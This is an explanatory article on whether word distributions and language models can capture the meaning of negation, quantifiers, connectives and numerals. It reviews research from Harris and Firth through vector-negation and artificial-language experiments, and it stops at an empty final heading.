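# Why learning from word distributions may miss the meaning of negation and numerals in language models

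## The distributional account of meaning and the argument about topic-independent words

Distributional semantics studies word meaning through the contexts in which words occur. It rests on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words occurring in similar contexts have similar meanings. Linguists formulated this hypothesis in the 1950s, and computer scientists later used it to represent each word as a list of numbers. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from the same kind of evidence on a far greater scale. The approach works well for content words, which describe things, properties or events ("raspberry", "heavy"). Researchers have been less sure about logical words, whose main contribution is to inference ("not", "and", "every"), and about numerals, whether written in digits or in words. People negate and count in the same way whether they are talking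 about dogs, taxes or galaxies, so if context is mostly a matter of topic, it is hard to see how anyone could learn what these words mean from context.

The American linguist Zellig Harris wanted to describe a language purely by where its elements occur relative to one another. His general principle was that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". In a 1954 paper, he compared "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer", an example that Brunila and LaViolette (2022) retell in *What company do words keep?*. "Oculist" shares almost all of its surroundings with "eye-doctor" but only some with "lawyer", so a linguist can infer that it is closer in meaning to "eye-doctor". Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, points out that the method is strong but the theory of meaning behind it is weak. The method concerns differences between words and does not establish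 what any word refers to. It also does not identify which kind of difference a gap in distribution reflects, and simple models that rely on it cannot tell synonyms from opposites. Relying on differences is awkward for logical words because, if two of them had the same distribution, Harris's method would give no sign that they differ in meaning.

The British linguist J. R. Firth is the best-known advocate of learning a word's meaning from the words around it. The field's slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955* (Firth, 1957). Firth was writing about the word "ass", which habitually follows "you silly" and "don't be such an". On the next page, which is seldom quoted, Firth makes an exception for "and", "the", "this", "for", "one" and "it". According to Firth, studying the company of these words is useful only because it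 shows that linguists need a more general, grammatical classification. He therefore did not expect the approach to work for "and".

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought that distributional methods might yield the rules for building sentences but not the rules for the logical relations between them. In 1954 he invited linguists and logicians to work together on syntax and semantics. Noam Chomsky rejected the invitation a year later, arguing that the artificial languages of logic were too unlike natural ones (*On the history of the question of whether natural language is "illogical"*, 2013).

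### From contexts to vectors

Abrusán, Asher and Van de Cruys (2018), in *Content vs. function words*, introduce the method with an invented noun. Someone who reads about tasty sooluceps, stale sooluceps and freshly baked sooluceps will guess that they are food, perhaps a type of cookie, because the adjectives give it away. A computer can do a crude version of this by counting. The same paper has a toy table of how often four nouns occur with four adjectives:

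| | raspberry | strawberry | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 728 | 1035 | 392 | 104 |
| tasty | 592 | 437 | 0 | 0 |
| fast | 1 | 0 | 487 | 393 |
| second-hand | 0 | 2 | 370 | 293 |

Each column is a word vector, a list of numbers that represents a word by its contexts. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per adjective. Words with similar contexts have arrows pointing in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity. To compute it for two vectors u and v, multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

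cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ) / (√(u₁² + … + uₙ²) × √(v₁² + … + vₙ²))

Arrows that point in the same direction score 1. Counts are never negative, so the lowest score is 0, for words that share no contexts.

For raspberry and strawberry, the products add up to 728 × 1035 + 592 × 437 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 1,012,184. The arrows are about 938.3 and 1,123.5 long, so the cosine is 1,012,184 / (938.3 × 1,123.5), or about 0.96. For raspberry and car, the products add up to 728 × 392 + 592 × 0 + 1 × 487 + 0 × 370 = 285,863. The car arrow is about 726.5 long, so the cosine is about 0.42. Nearly all of it comes from the "red" row, since raspberries and cars are both often red. Trucks in the table are red less often, and the cosine for raspberry and truck is about 0.16.

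Raw counts give too much weight to contexts that occur with almost any word, and real systems correct for this. *Distributional Models of Word Meaning* (Lenci, 2018) gives an example with the nouns "bike", "car", "dog" and "lion" and nine verbs. "Get" accounts for 45 of the 121 occurrences, far more than any other verb, but it occurs with each noun about as often as chance would predict. A common weighting scheme, positive pointwise mutual information, divides how often a word and a context occur together by how often they would if they were independent, takes the logarithm, and replaces negative results with zero. After weighting, "get" has a value of 0 for "bike", "car" and "dog" and 0.26 for "lion". "Bite", which occurs only six times but always with "lion", has a value of 2.75 for that noun.

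Many systems went further and removed the most common words, called "stop words", before counting. These are largely function words, a group that includes the logical words. Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2022), in *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models*, trace the term to 1960 and say the practice was meant to save computing time and improve search results. This is sensible when searching for documents on a subject, because a word that is equally common in every document does not help identify the relevant ones.

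A full table for real text covers many thousands of contexts and is mostly zeros, so researchers usually compress it to a few hundred dimensions. When Abrusán and colleagues did this with the text of Wikipedia, many of the new dimensions aligned with topics. For example, "ferry", "bus", "freight" and "Heathrow" scored high on one dimension, and "bathroom", "lounge" and "patio" scored high on another. Much of the information in such vectors is therefore about topics.

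### How language models extend the method

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts missing or following ones. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "so long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Each token starts out as a vector, usually called an embedding. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that this bottom layer closely resembles the older distributional models. Further layers then change the vectors based on the surrounding text. Attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, are important to this step. Jurafsky and Martin describe heads that connect a verb's object to its verb, and others that connect a pronoun to an earlier mention of the same person. Finally, the model computes a score for each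 candidate token, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities.

A count-based model represents "not" only as a single vector. A language model also starts with a vector for "not", but it has a mechanism through which "not" can alter the vectors of other words in the sentence. It can therefore still capture negation when the starting vector is uninformative, provided that training shapes this mechanism correctly.

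In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. (Some models, such as BERT, instead learn to fill gaps using the text on both sides.) *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) observes that distributional information is in a sense all that a model has directly available during pretraining. In post-training, developers train the model on instructions with good responses, then on pairs of responses of which people or another model preferred one, and then on tasks with a clear right answer, such as mathematics and logic puzzles. If a model handles "not" or long division well after being rewarded for right answers, the rewards may explain its success, so that success is weaker evidence about what a model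 can learn from word distributions.

### What topic-independence means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* discusses a rough test proposed by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Expressions are topic-neutral if a foreigner who understood only those expressions in an English paragraph would get no clue to what the paragraph was about. This is close to statistical independence, where a word carries no information about the topic. But the test is hard to apply because a paragraph's subject can be described at many levels of generality. A foreigner who understands "was always" learns that the paragraph is about events in time, and one who understands "every" or "a few" learns that it is about separate, countable things.

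Logicians have a sharper criterion, permutation invariance. A permutation rearranges the individuals in a collection, sending each to a member of the same collection and no two to the same one. An expression is permutation-invariant if no permutation changes what it denotes.

Suppose there are five animals: the dogs Rex, Fido and Bella and the cats Felix and Tom. The three dogs and Tom are asleep. "Exactly three dogs are asleep" has the form "exactly three A are B", with A = {Rex, Fido, Bella} and B = {Rex, Fido, Bella, Tom}, and it is true. If we swap Rex and Felix wherever they occur, A becomes {Felix, Fido, Bella} and B becomes {Felix, Fido, Bella, Tom}. These sets still have exactly three members in common, so "exactly three A are B" is still true, even though A is no longer the set of dogs and B is no longer the set of sleepers. Any such swap would leave the sentence true, because its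 truth depends only on how many members A and B share, and swapping individuals does not change that number.

"Every" also passes the test. "Every A is B" is true when all of A lies inside B, and a swap doesn't change that. "Not" passes too. It turns a set into its complement, which is everything outside the set. In the example, Felix is the only animal not asleep, so the complement of B is {Felix}, and the swap turns this into {Rex}. Taking the complement after the swap gives the same result, because Felix is then in B and Rex is the only animal outside it. "Is a dog" fails the test because it applies to Rex and not to Felix. Proper names also fail.

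The criterion does not quite match the logical words of English, as Abrusán and colleagues point out. "Exist" meets it, because it applies to everything and no swap can affect that, yet few people would group it with "not" and "and". "Every" has the opposite problem. A logician's "every" meets the criterion, but the English word is sensitive to the kind of thing it is about. It only goes with countable things, so nobody says "every milk is in the fridge". "Three" has the same restriction.

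Numerals are a borderline case for another reason. The logician Solomon Feferman proposed a stricter criterion, which requires a logical word's meaning to be preserved even under mappings that send two individuals to the same one. "Not" and "every" meet this criterion, but "exactly three" does not, because merging individuals changes how many there are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feferman objected that permutation invariance counts too much mathematics as logic, and there is no compelling reason to treat any one of the invariance conditions as the true border. Whether "three" is a logical word or a mathematical one thus depends on the criterion, though under either it applies equally to dogs and galaxies.

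### The argument and its authors' reservations

Abrusán and colleagues put the case against learning logical words from distributions in a single sentence. With the intermediate steps filled in, it runs:

1. A word vector depends only on the contexts in which the word occurs, so two words get vectors with different directions only if their contexts differ.
2. The logical meaning of a word is the same in every topic. "Every" contributes the same thing to a sentence about dogs as to one about taxes.
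3. So a word's logical meaning does not make it more common in the company of one topic's vocabulary than of another's.
4. So logical meanings leave no trace in word vectors, and words with only a logical meaning should all get the same vector.

The four adjectives in the toy table occur 2,259, 1,029, 881 and 665 times in total. A purely logical word that occurred with them in the same proportions might have counts of 226, 103, 88 and 67, and another that was twice as common would have counts of 452, 206, 176 and 134. Their vectors would differ in length but not direction, so their cosine would be 1. Even if one word meant "every" and the other meant "not", the vectors would not reflect that difference in meaning. Weighting makes the problem worse, because both words occur with each adjective as often as chance predicts, so every entry drops to zero apart from rounding.

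The record up to 2018 fits the argument. Distributional methods had been very successful at capturing synonyms and relations such as that between "dog" and "animal", but Abrusán and colleagues saw very little evidence that these methods could do the same for the semantic properties of function words. Still, the researchers argue that nearly all words mix logical and non-logical meaning in different proportions, and they reject the idea that English has a separate class of purely logical words. "Some" has the logical meaning that there is at least one such thing, but "some guy called you" also suggests that the speaker does not know who it was, while "there is some milk in the fridge" carries no such suggestion. They argue that English "a", "some" and "any" and German "ein", "irgendein" and "etwas" differ in these additional shades of meaning and not in their logic. Content words are mixtures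 too. "Heavy" always places something on a scale, but the rest of its meaning shifts with the noun, as in "heavy elephant" and "heavy bleeding". Distributional methods can pick up the part that shifts, and Abrusán and colleagues found traces of it in their own experiment with "a", "any", "some" and "every".

This picture is persuasive, and it changes what the argument can establish. Step 4 would hold for a layer of meaning found in many words, but hardly any real word would have the blank vector it predicts. That also makes the argument harder to refute, because the vectors for "every" and "some" might differ considerably solely because of the unidentified caller and similar shades of use. Different vectors are therefore not enough to show that a system has learned the logical meaning of "every". The evidence has to include correct inferences with the word, for example from "every dog is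 asleep" and "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is asleep".

### Topical company, word order and the order of sentences

Step 3 follows from step 2 only if "context" means which words turn up in the same stretch of text. This is only one of several senses of "distribution". Firth wrote that the question "Distribution of what, where and how?" could have many different answers, a remark that Brunila and LaViolette discuss.

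Sahlgren separates two kinds of model that people often treat as interchangeable. Models that count which words occur together in a text region find words that combine, such as "wolf" and "hungry". Models that compare the neighbours of words find words that can replace each other, such as "thirsty" and "hungry" in "the wolf is hungry". Lenci's examples are "car" and "race", which are similar because they share documents, and "car" and "van", which are similar because they share neighbours. Differences in which words can replace each other count somewhat against the prediction that all logical words get the same vector. "Every", "some" and "no" come before nouns, while "and" mostly comes between two expressions of the same kind, so a model that is sensitive to position could separate "every" from "and" without information about topics. It would have much more difficulty separating "every"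 from "no", because they can fill the same slot in most sentences, even though they give those sentences nearly opposite meanings.

Many count-based models ignore word order even within a small window around the target word. They treat the context as a bag of words, so "every dog bit a man" and "a dog bit every man" produce the same bag. Lenci notes that Harris had warned that "language is not merely a bag of words". A language model, by contrast, receives words in order, in long passages of consecutive sentences.

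That last kind of evidence could matter most for logical words, since their meaning largely consists in relations between sentences, such as entailment and inconsistency. One sentence entails another when the second is true in every situation in which the first is. Two sentences are inconsistent when they cannot both be true, as with "Maria is a mother" and "Maria is not a mother", an example from Kalouli and colleagues. A speaker who has just asserted one of these will rarely go on to assert the other, and the same holds for "the tax is due" and "the tax is not due". Because this pattern does not vary with the topic, a learner that can detect it has examples in texts on every subject. Jurafsky and Martin give an example within a single sentence, where the word missing after "The room wasn't just big it was" is "enormous". A model has to make some use of "wasn't just" to predict that word,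 and the same construction can describe prices or headaches.

So step 2 can be true and step 3 false if "context" includes the text that follows. This leaves open whether ordinary text contains enough of these patterns to single out the meaning of "not" or "every", and whether a model trained on it would learn that meaning or something simpler that predicts almost as well.

### Counting things and naming numbers

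Unlike "not" and "every", a numeral can either count things, as in "three dogs are asleep", or name a number, as in "3 + 4 = 7". A single school problem can require both uses. In one from Jurafsky and Martin, Albert buys 2 large pizzas with 16 slices each and 2 small ones with 8 slices each, and eats everything. The first "2" counts pizzas, but in the solution, 2 × 16 = 32, it names a number.

Permutation invariance separates these two uses of numerals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expressions such as "exactly three", which state how many things of some kind there are, pass the test. The number 0 fails because it is one particular object among others, and the relation of being the successor of a number also fails. A numeral that names a number behaves in this respect like a proper name. The topic-independence argument therefore applies directly to "three dogs" but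 much less to "3 + 4", where the numeral has a subject matter, arithmetic, and typically appears with other numerals and signs such as "+". The logician Gottlob Frege, however, regarded numbers as genuine objects and still took arithmetic to be completely general, because its basic propositions extend to everything that can be thought. If topic-neutrality is universal applicability, as on this conception, both uses of a numeral are topic-independent.

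Calculation also requires a procedure. "The square root of 4 is 2" occurs in many texts, and a model can learn it the same way it learns who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. The sum 48,317 + 26,905 may never have occurred in the model's training text. One way to get it right is to add the digits column by column from the right, carrying 1 whenever a column totals 10 or more, which gives 75,222. A person can know what each of these numerals means and still forget to carry. The same may be true of a language model, so a wrong sum does not by itself show that the model has failed to learn what the numerals mean.

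## Determiners and negation in vectors built from word counts

Determiners are words that introduce a noun, such as "a", "some" and "every". If logical meaning leaves no trace in a word's contexts, the vectors for determiners and for "not" should contain none of that meaning. Between 2003 and 2020, several groups of researchers looked for such traces in word vectors built from counts or by closely related methods. None of their systems was a transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models. The results are still useful because these older vectors contain little besides word distributions, which makes it easier to see what distributions provide on their own.

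### Four determiners in 30 dimensions

Abrusán and colleagues studied "a", "any", "some" and "every" in two collections of text: Wikipedia, with about 1 billion words, and unpublished novels from the web, with about 1.5 billion. In each collection, they counted how often each of 5,000 nouns occurred with each determiner in each of 80,000 grammatical contexts. A grammatical context is another word and its relation to the noun. In "she did not show any emotion", the noun "emotion" has the determiner "any", and one of its contexts is being the object of "show". The counts fill a three-way table with 1.6 billion cells (5,000 × 4 × 80,000). The researchers weighted the counts with a three-way version of pointwise mutual information, so that a combination received a high weight only if it was more common than chance would predict.

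They then compressed the table by factorisation, which approximates a large table as the sum of a few simple patterns. Suppose "every day" occurs 40 times, "every minute" 20 times, "some food" 30 times and "some help" 15 times, and no other combination occurs. Two patterns can reproduce these counts. One links "every" to "day" and "minute", with twice as much weight on "day", and the other links "some" to "food" and "help", with twice as much weight on "food". The actual factorisation used 30 such patterns, called latent dimensions, and gave each noun, determiner and context a weight on every dimension. The dimensions have no labels, so someone has to work out what each one captures by reading the words with the highest weights.

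The table below shows how many dimensions each determiner dominated, and how Abrusán and colleagues interpreted the ones from the novels.

| Determiner | Dimensions in novels | Dimensions in Wikipedia | Interpretation (novels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | 5 | 3 | uncertainty or indifference about identity ("for some reason"); amounts ("some food"); kinds ("some sort") |
| every | 3 | 1 | time ("every minute"); parts of a whole ("every inch"); one with no clear meaning |
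| any | 1 | 3 | negative contexts ("without any warning") |
| a | 21 | 23 | mostly topics, such as law and publishing; phrases such as "with a grin"; several with no clear meaning |

No dimension corresponded to "all" or "at least one". The result for "any" came closest to logic, because negation was among its highest-ranked modifiers, along with "could" and "would". But this ranking only reflects that "any" tends to occur near "not", and contains no information about how "not" affects a sentence.

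The lack of a logical dimension is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the method would have missed logical information that the vectors contained in some other form. A latent dimension distinguishes some contexts from others, but "every" has the same logical meaning in all its contexts, so that meaning cannot distinguish any of them. Abrusán and colleagues make this point and were not surprised by the result. The experiment also included only one logical contrast, between "every" and the words "a", "any" and "some", which the researchers say do not differ in logical meaning.

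The positive findings depend on the researchers' own reading of word lists. They could not interpret some of the dimensions, and they acknowledge that selecting the interesting ones can look like cherry-picking. Their best defence is that Hungarian has separate words for several of the uses they found for "some". "Valami" suggests uncertainty about identity, "valamilyen" means "some kind of", and "valamennyi" means "some amount of". A dimension is less likely to be an accident if another language has a word for it. This defence does not cover "every", and the researchers concede that the time dimension they found for that word may simply reflect how common phrases like "every day" are.

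### Entailment between quantified phrases

Logical meaning might also show up in the relation between two vectors, even if no single dimension corresponds to it. In *Entailment above the word level in distributional semantics*, Baroni, Bernardi and colleagues (2012) had already tested whether a program could learn from vectors that "many dogs" entails "some dogs", meaning that whatever is true of many dogs is true of some dogs.

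They used 12 quantifiers, or determiners that indicate quantity: "all", "both", "each", "either", "every", "few", "many", "most", "much", "no", "several" and "some". From 2.83 billion tokens of text, they built a vector for each whole phrase, such as "every cat", by counting the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the sentences where it occurred. They chose 30 ordered pairs of quantifiers for which it was clear whether the first entails the second. It does in 13 pairs, such as "all" and "some", and does not in the other 17. They combined these pairs with nouns, using the same noun in both phrases, to get 15,992 cases. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard program that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into two classes.

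They always tested the program on combinations missing from its training examples. It classified 78.1% of cases correctly when they held out one pair of quantifiers at a time, and 71.0% when they held out every pair containing a particular quantifier. Always answering "does not entail" would have scored 52.9%, and a rule based on cosine similarity scored 53.1%.

This is evidence against the claim that logical meanings leave no trace in distributions, especially since the vectors came from counts of content words. But the program may have succeeded without learning what each quantifier means. In the 30 pairs, the first phrase always entails the second if the first contains "all", "each" or "every", and never does if the second contains one of these words. Pairs with these words supply 54% of the cases. To classify them correctly, the program only needed to detect that "every cat" resembles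 "all cats" and "each cat", and then use the order of the two phrases. The results for individual held-out quantifiers fit this explanation. Accuracy was 98% for "each" and 95% for "every", but 55% for "some", 44% for "both" and 34% for "either". Baroni and colleagues did not determine which properties of the vectors the program had used, and left that to future work.

When they gave the program vectors for the quantifiers alone, without nouns, accuracy on unseen quantifiers fell to 56.0%, only a little better than always answering "does not entail". Most of the information that carried over to new quantifiers was therefore in the vectors for phrases such as "every cat" rather than in the vector for "every".

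The experiment left out two important contrasts. It never paired "every" with "no", which are especially hard to separate by distribution. The only pair with "no" tested whether "many dogs" entails "no dogs", and the program got about half of those cases right. The study also never changed the noun within a pair. Entailment goes from a broad noun to a narrow one with "all" ("all animals breathe" entails "all cats breathe"), but from narrow to broad with "some" ("some cats like cheese" entails "some animals like cheese"). *Challenges for Distributional Compositional Semantics* (2012), the source of these examples, argues that this reversal is incompatible with linear operations, which only multiply entries by fixed numbers and add them up. Most vector models of the time used linear operations to combine words.

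### Why opposites get similar vectors

Almost anything that can be hot can also be cold, so both words occur with "soup", "water" and "weather". They differ mainly in their position on one scale, so their vectors have a high cosine similarity, just as those of synonyms do. Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017) note in *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives* that the same problem affects explicit negation. "A dog was barking" and "no dog was barking" contradict each other, but both contain "barking", which makes the vectors for "a dog" and "no dog" more alike.

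Aina, Bernardi and Fernández measured this effect in *A distributional study of negated adjectives and antonyms*. They treated each negated adjective, such as "not cold", as a single word and trained vectors with word2vec, a small neural network that learns by predicting words from their neighbours. For "not cold", for example, they took its cosine similarity to "hot" and subtracted its similarity to "cold". If adding "not" turned an adjective into its opposite, the difference would be positive. It averaged −0.19 for opposites with different roots, such as "hot" and "cold", and −0.04 for pairs such as "happy" and "unhappy". So negated adjectives were typically closer to the adjective itself than to its opposite.

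This is partly because something that is not cold may only be lukewarm. But the average was also −0.19 for pairs with hardly any middle ground, such as "dead" and "alive", although there were only 28 such cases. "Not dead" was closer to "dead" than to "alive". Aina and colleagues suggest that people often negate an adjective to contradict an expectation or to be polite, so they use the negated adjective in different situations from the opposite adjective. For example, someone is more likely to say "he's not dead" when there was reason to think he was. The vectors reflect these situations, even when the two expressions are logically equivalent.

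### Negation as the removal of a topic

Some researchers instead defined negation by hand, as an operation on the vectors of other words. Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, designed such an operation for search engines. A user who wants pages about rocks may get pages about rock music, and would like to search for "rock NOT music". For two vectors a and b, the operation is:

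a NOT b = a − ((a · b) / (b · b)) b

Here a · b is the sum of products in the numerator of the cosine formula. The term after the minus sign is the projection of a onto b, the part of a that points along b. Subtracting it leaves a vector at right angles to b, so its cosine with b is 0.

*Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) also uses "rock" and "music" as its example. Suppose the counts for the contexts "guitar", "concert" and "cliff" are a = (5, 5, 6) for "rock" and b = (3, 1, 0) for "music". Then a · b = 15 + 5 + 0 = 20 and b · b = 9 + 1 + 0 = 10, so (a · b)/(b · b) = 2. Subtracting 2 × (3, 1, 0) from (5, 5, 6) leaves (−1, 3, 6). The dot product of this vector and the "music" vector is −3 + 3 + 0 = 0, which confirms that they are orthogonal.

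Now suppose the collection contains a concert review with the vector (2, 1, 0) and a climbing guide with the vector (0, 0, 4). Here are their cosine similarities to the query before and after the subtraction:

| | rock | rock NOT music |
|---|---|---|
| concert review | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| climbing guide | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The review drops to the bottom even if the word "music" never occurs in it. A conventional search engine, which only removes pages containing the unwanted word, would keep it. In tests, Widdows found that vector negation reduced the number of synonyms and neighbours of the unwanted word by up to 76% compared with the conventional method.

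Widdows's operation is useful for search, but it does not reverse a truth value. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and negating it again restores the original. But applying "NOT music" again to (−1, 3, 6) subtracts nothing, because that vector has no part left along "music", so the original "rock" vector does not come back. Applying it to "music" itself gives (3, 1, 0) − (3, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 0), although "this is not music" is a meaningful claim. The operation can also remove too much. Kruszewski and colleagues give the example of someone who is Italian but not Roman. That person still has a lot in common with Romans, such as speaking Italian, but the operation would remove everything along the "Roman" direction.

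Lewis (2020), in *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, came closer to logical negation by representing each word as a matrix, a square table of numbers. In this system, "not w" is I − w, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. Negating twice restores the original, since I − (I − w) = w. The formula also reverses entailments, as logic requires: if "dog" entails "animal", then "not an animal" entails "not a dog". But Lewis chose this formula rather than deriving it from text, and the word matrices relied on WordNet, a hand-made database that already lists dogs as a kind of animal. The system therefore shows that vector methods can accommodate logical negation, but it provides no evidence that a model can learn it from word distributions.

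### "Not" as an operation without content

Something that is not blue usually still has a colour. Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, concluded that "not" should change only part of a word's representation. They divided the representation into a domain, such as colour, a value, such as blue, and a function, which determines how the word affects its neighbours. Negation keeps the domain and the function the same and multiplies the value by −μ, where μ is between 0 and 1.

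For example, suppose "bad" has the value −1 and μ is 0.5. Then "not bad" has the value 0.5, which is weaker praise than "good", which would be 1. "Not not bad" has the value −0.25, which is close to neutral. In logic, two negations cancel out, but Hermann and colleagues deliberately gave this up to match how people use such phrases.

They then asked whether an existing type of neural network could represent negation in this way. Networks of this type give each word both a vector v for its content and a matrix M for its effect on neighbouring words. In a simplified version, two words a and b combine as follows:

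- vector of the phrase = M_a v_b + M_b v_a
- matrix of the phrase = M_a + M_b

Suppose each word has a vector and a matrix. "Not" should change an adjective's value and contribute no content of its own, so its vector has to be zero and its matrix has to make the change. But "not blue" should also affect its neighbours in the same way that "blue" does, so the phrase's matrix has to equal the matrix of "blue". This is only possible if the matrix of "not" is zero, and a zero matrix cannot change anything, so the two requirements contradict each other. If "not" keeps its matrix, some of its effect spreads to the rest of the sentence, and "this car is not blue" ends up describing something that is not quite a car. To solve this, Hermann and colleagues gave each word an additional number that controls how much of its matrix passes to the larger phrase. This number is zero for "not".

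The contradiction applies only to the simplified network. The original also had a non-linear step, which its designers had used to teach it propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Hermann and colleagues removed that step to make the logic explicit in the model's structure, and they argued that a simple non-linear step would not have solved the problem. They ran no experiments, and Kruszewski and colleagues objected that they saw no way to learn separate domains and values from text on a large scale.

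The topic-independence argument predicts that purely logical words would all get the same uninformative vector. The proposal by Hermann and colleagues makes this prediction less damaging. They deliberately give "not" a vector of zeros, because they treat it as an operator whose meaning lies entirely in what it does to other words. An uninformative vector is then no problem as long as the model can learn the operation, but the paper does not say how a model could learn it from text.

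### What "not a dog" suggests

People are far more likely to say "this is not a dog, it is a wolf" than "this is not a dog, it is a screwdriver". Logic does not explain the difference, since neither a wolf nor a screwdriver is a dog. Kruszewski and colleagues use the term conversational negation for the way denying one thing suggests a limited set of alternatives, usually similar things. They predicted that word vectors would be good at identifying these alternatives.

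The researchers combined 50 nouns with possible alternatives to make 2,649 pairs. The alternatives included related words from WordNet, words that people associate with the noun, names of similar-looking things, and unrelated nouns. At least ten people rated each pair's plausibility from 1 to 5 in each of two kinds of sentence. One kind corrects a mistake, as in "this is not a dog, it is a wolf". The other offers a substitute for something missing, as in "there is no dog here, but there is a wolf". The kind of sentence sometimes affected plausibility. For example, "There is no castle here, but there is a prince" is reasonable, but "This is not a castle, it is a prince" is odd. Removing pairs on which the raters disagreed too much left 1,231 pairs for "this is not" and 1,203 for "there is no".

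The table shows how well several methods predicted the average ratings on held-out data. The simplest model used only the cosine similarity between the two nouns. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions and ratings lie on a straight line.

| Method | "This is not" | "There is no" |
|---|---|---|
| cosine between the nouns | 0.860 | 0.893 |
| cosine between phrase vectors | 0.703 | 0.775 |
| phrase vectors plus training on ratings | 0.872 | 0.902 |
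| the researchers' own ratings | 0.885 | 0.928 |

The simple model did almost as well as the researchers' own ratings, which they used to estimate the best possible result. A high correlation was somewhat easier to reach because about a third of the remaining pairs were unrelated nouns, which almost everyone rated as implausible. But correlations were also high within most of the other types of pair, so the model did more than separate related nouns from unrelated ones.

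The simple model does not represent "not" at all. It compares only "dog" with "wolf", so it would give "this looks like a dog, but it might be a wolf" the same score as the negated sentence. It uses the similarity between content words to predict which alternatives come to mind when the conversation is about dogs. Phrase vectors did take the negation into account, but without training on the ratings they made the predictions worse. The researchers also tried treating "not" as a separate operation applied to "this is a hawk", but abandoned this approach because it performed poorly in early tests.

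The difference between similarity and negation matters most when the two nouns mean the same thing. For "this is not a dog, it is a dog", the cosine is 1, so the model would give this contradiction the highest plausibility rating. The researchers discarded the 50 such pairs they had included because the ratings were too inconsistent. They also note that the data contained too few synonyms, such as "automobile" and "car", for which the model would make almost the same mistake. Because the cosine is the same whichever noun comes first, the model also cannot explain why "there is no cat here, but there is an animal" sounds better than "there is no animal here, but there is a cat".

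For future work, Kruszewski and colleagues proposed treating negation as a function that takes the negated word and gives probabilities for what the speaker will say next. Things similar to the negated word would get high probabilities, but anything too similar would get a very low one, which would rule out "this is not an automobile, it is a car". They hoped a model could learn these properties from text. Their count-based vectors were poorly suited to this because they recorded only which words shared a sentence, not the order of the words. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so whenever "this is not a dog" occurs in its training text, it is trained to predict what follows.

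## What text by truthful speakers can teach about "and", "or" and "not"

Someone trying to tell the truth might write "it is cold or it is not cold", but not "it is cold and it is not cold". Patterns like this could help a model distinguish "and" from "or" if a word's context includes the rest of the sentence and the sentences around it, not just the topic. To test how much models can learn this way, researchers have trained them on artificial languages, where the researchers control both what each sentence means and why a speaker would choose it.

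### "And" and "or" in 100,000 formulas

Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021), in *AND does not mean OR*, trained small language models on formulas of propositional logic. The formulas combined 5,000 simple statements, written sym1, sym2 and so on, using "and", "or" and "not". Each operator had five synonymous words. A model that learned their meanings should give the five words for "and" similar vectors that differ from the vectors for "or".

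The researchers generated four training texts of 100,000 formulas each:

| Text | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Grammatical | any well-formed formula, including "sym1 and not sym1" |
| Truthful | only formulas that are true in at least one situation, which excludes "sym1 and not sym1" |
| Informative | the shortest formula that is true in two chosen situations and false in two others |
| Truth values stated | a truthful formula followed by truth values that make it true, such as "sym1 and not sym2", then "sym1 true, sym2 false" |

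In the grammatical text, "and" and "or" can occur in the same places, each joining two formulas inside a pair of brackets. Swapping the two words throughout would produce another text that the same grammar could have produced. In the truthful text, the swap would be detectable because it would turn the permitted formula "sym1 or not sym1" into the forbidden "sym1 and not sym1".

To test the vectors, Traylor and colleagues picked one word for each operator as an example and assigned each of the other 12 words to the example with the highest cosine similarity. They repeated this for all 125 possible choices of examples. Guessing would be 33% accurate. A model that always classified words for "not" correctly but guessed between "and" and "or" would be 67% accurate, with all four remaining words for "not" and half of the other eight correct.

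Nearly all the models separated "not" from "and" and "or". Traylor and colleagues think this is probably because "not" applies to one formula, whereas "and" and "or" each join two. The result is therefore little evidence that the models learned anything about negation. A model could also separate an operator meaning "it is well known that" from "and" and "or", because it too would apply to one formula.

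The differences in accuracy came almost entirely from "and" and "or". Accuracy was lowest with the grammatical text and highest when the text stated the truth values. Truthful text helped the two transformers but not the two LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time. Informative text was not clearly better than truthful text. Only the smaller transformer fully distinguished "and" from "or", and only when the text stated the truth values.

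Truthfulness may have helped so little because contradictions were rare to begin with. When the smaller transformer generated 1,000 formulas after training on the grammatical text, about 2.3% were well-formed but contradictory. Excluding contradictions from the training text therefore probably changed it very little. Training on the truthful text also did not fully teach the model to avoid contradictions, which still made up about 1.8% of its formulas.

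The largest of these models had only 545,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while today's language models have many billions. Traylor and colleagues found that varying the amount of text and the number of simple statements had little effect, but they avoided larger models because these quickly overfitted the data. They also examined only each word's starting vector, the one it has before the model takes context into account. If "and" and "or" had the same starting vector, the model could never treat them differently, but a small difference might be enough because later layers can amplify it. A test based on cosine similarity could easily miss such a difference.

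### Learning from equations

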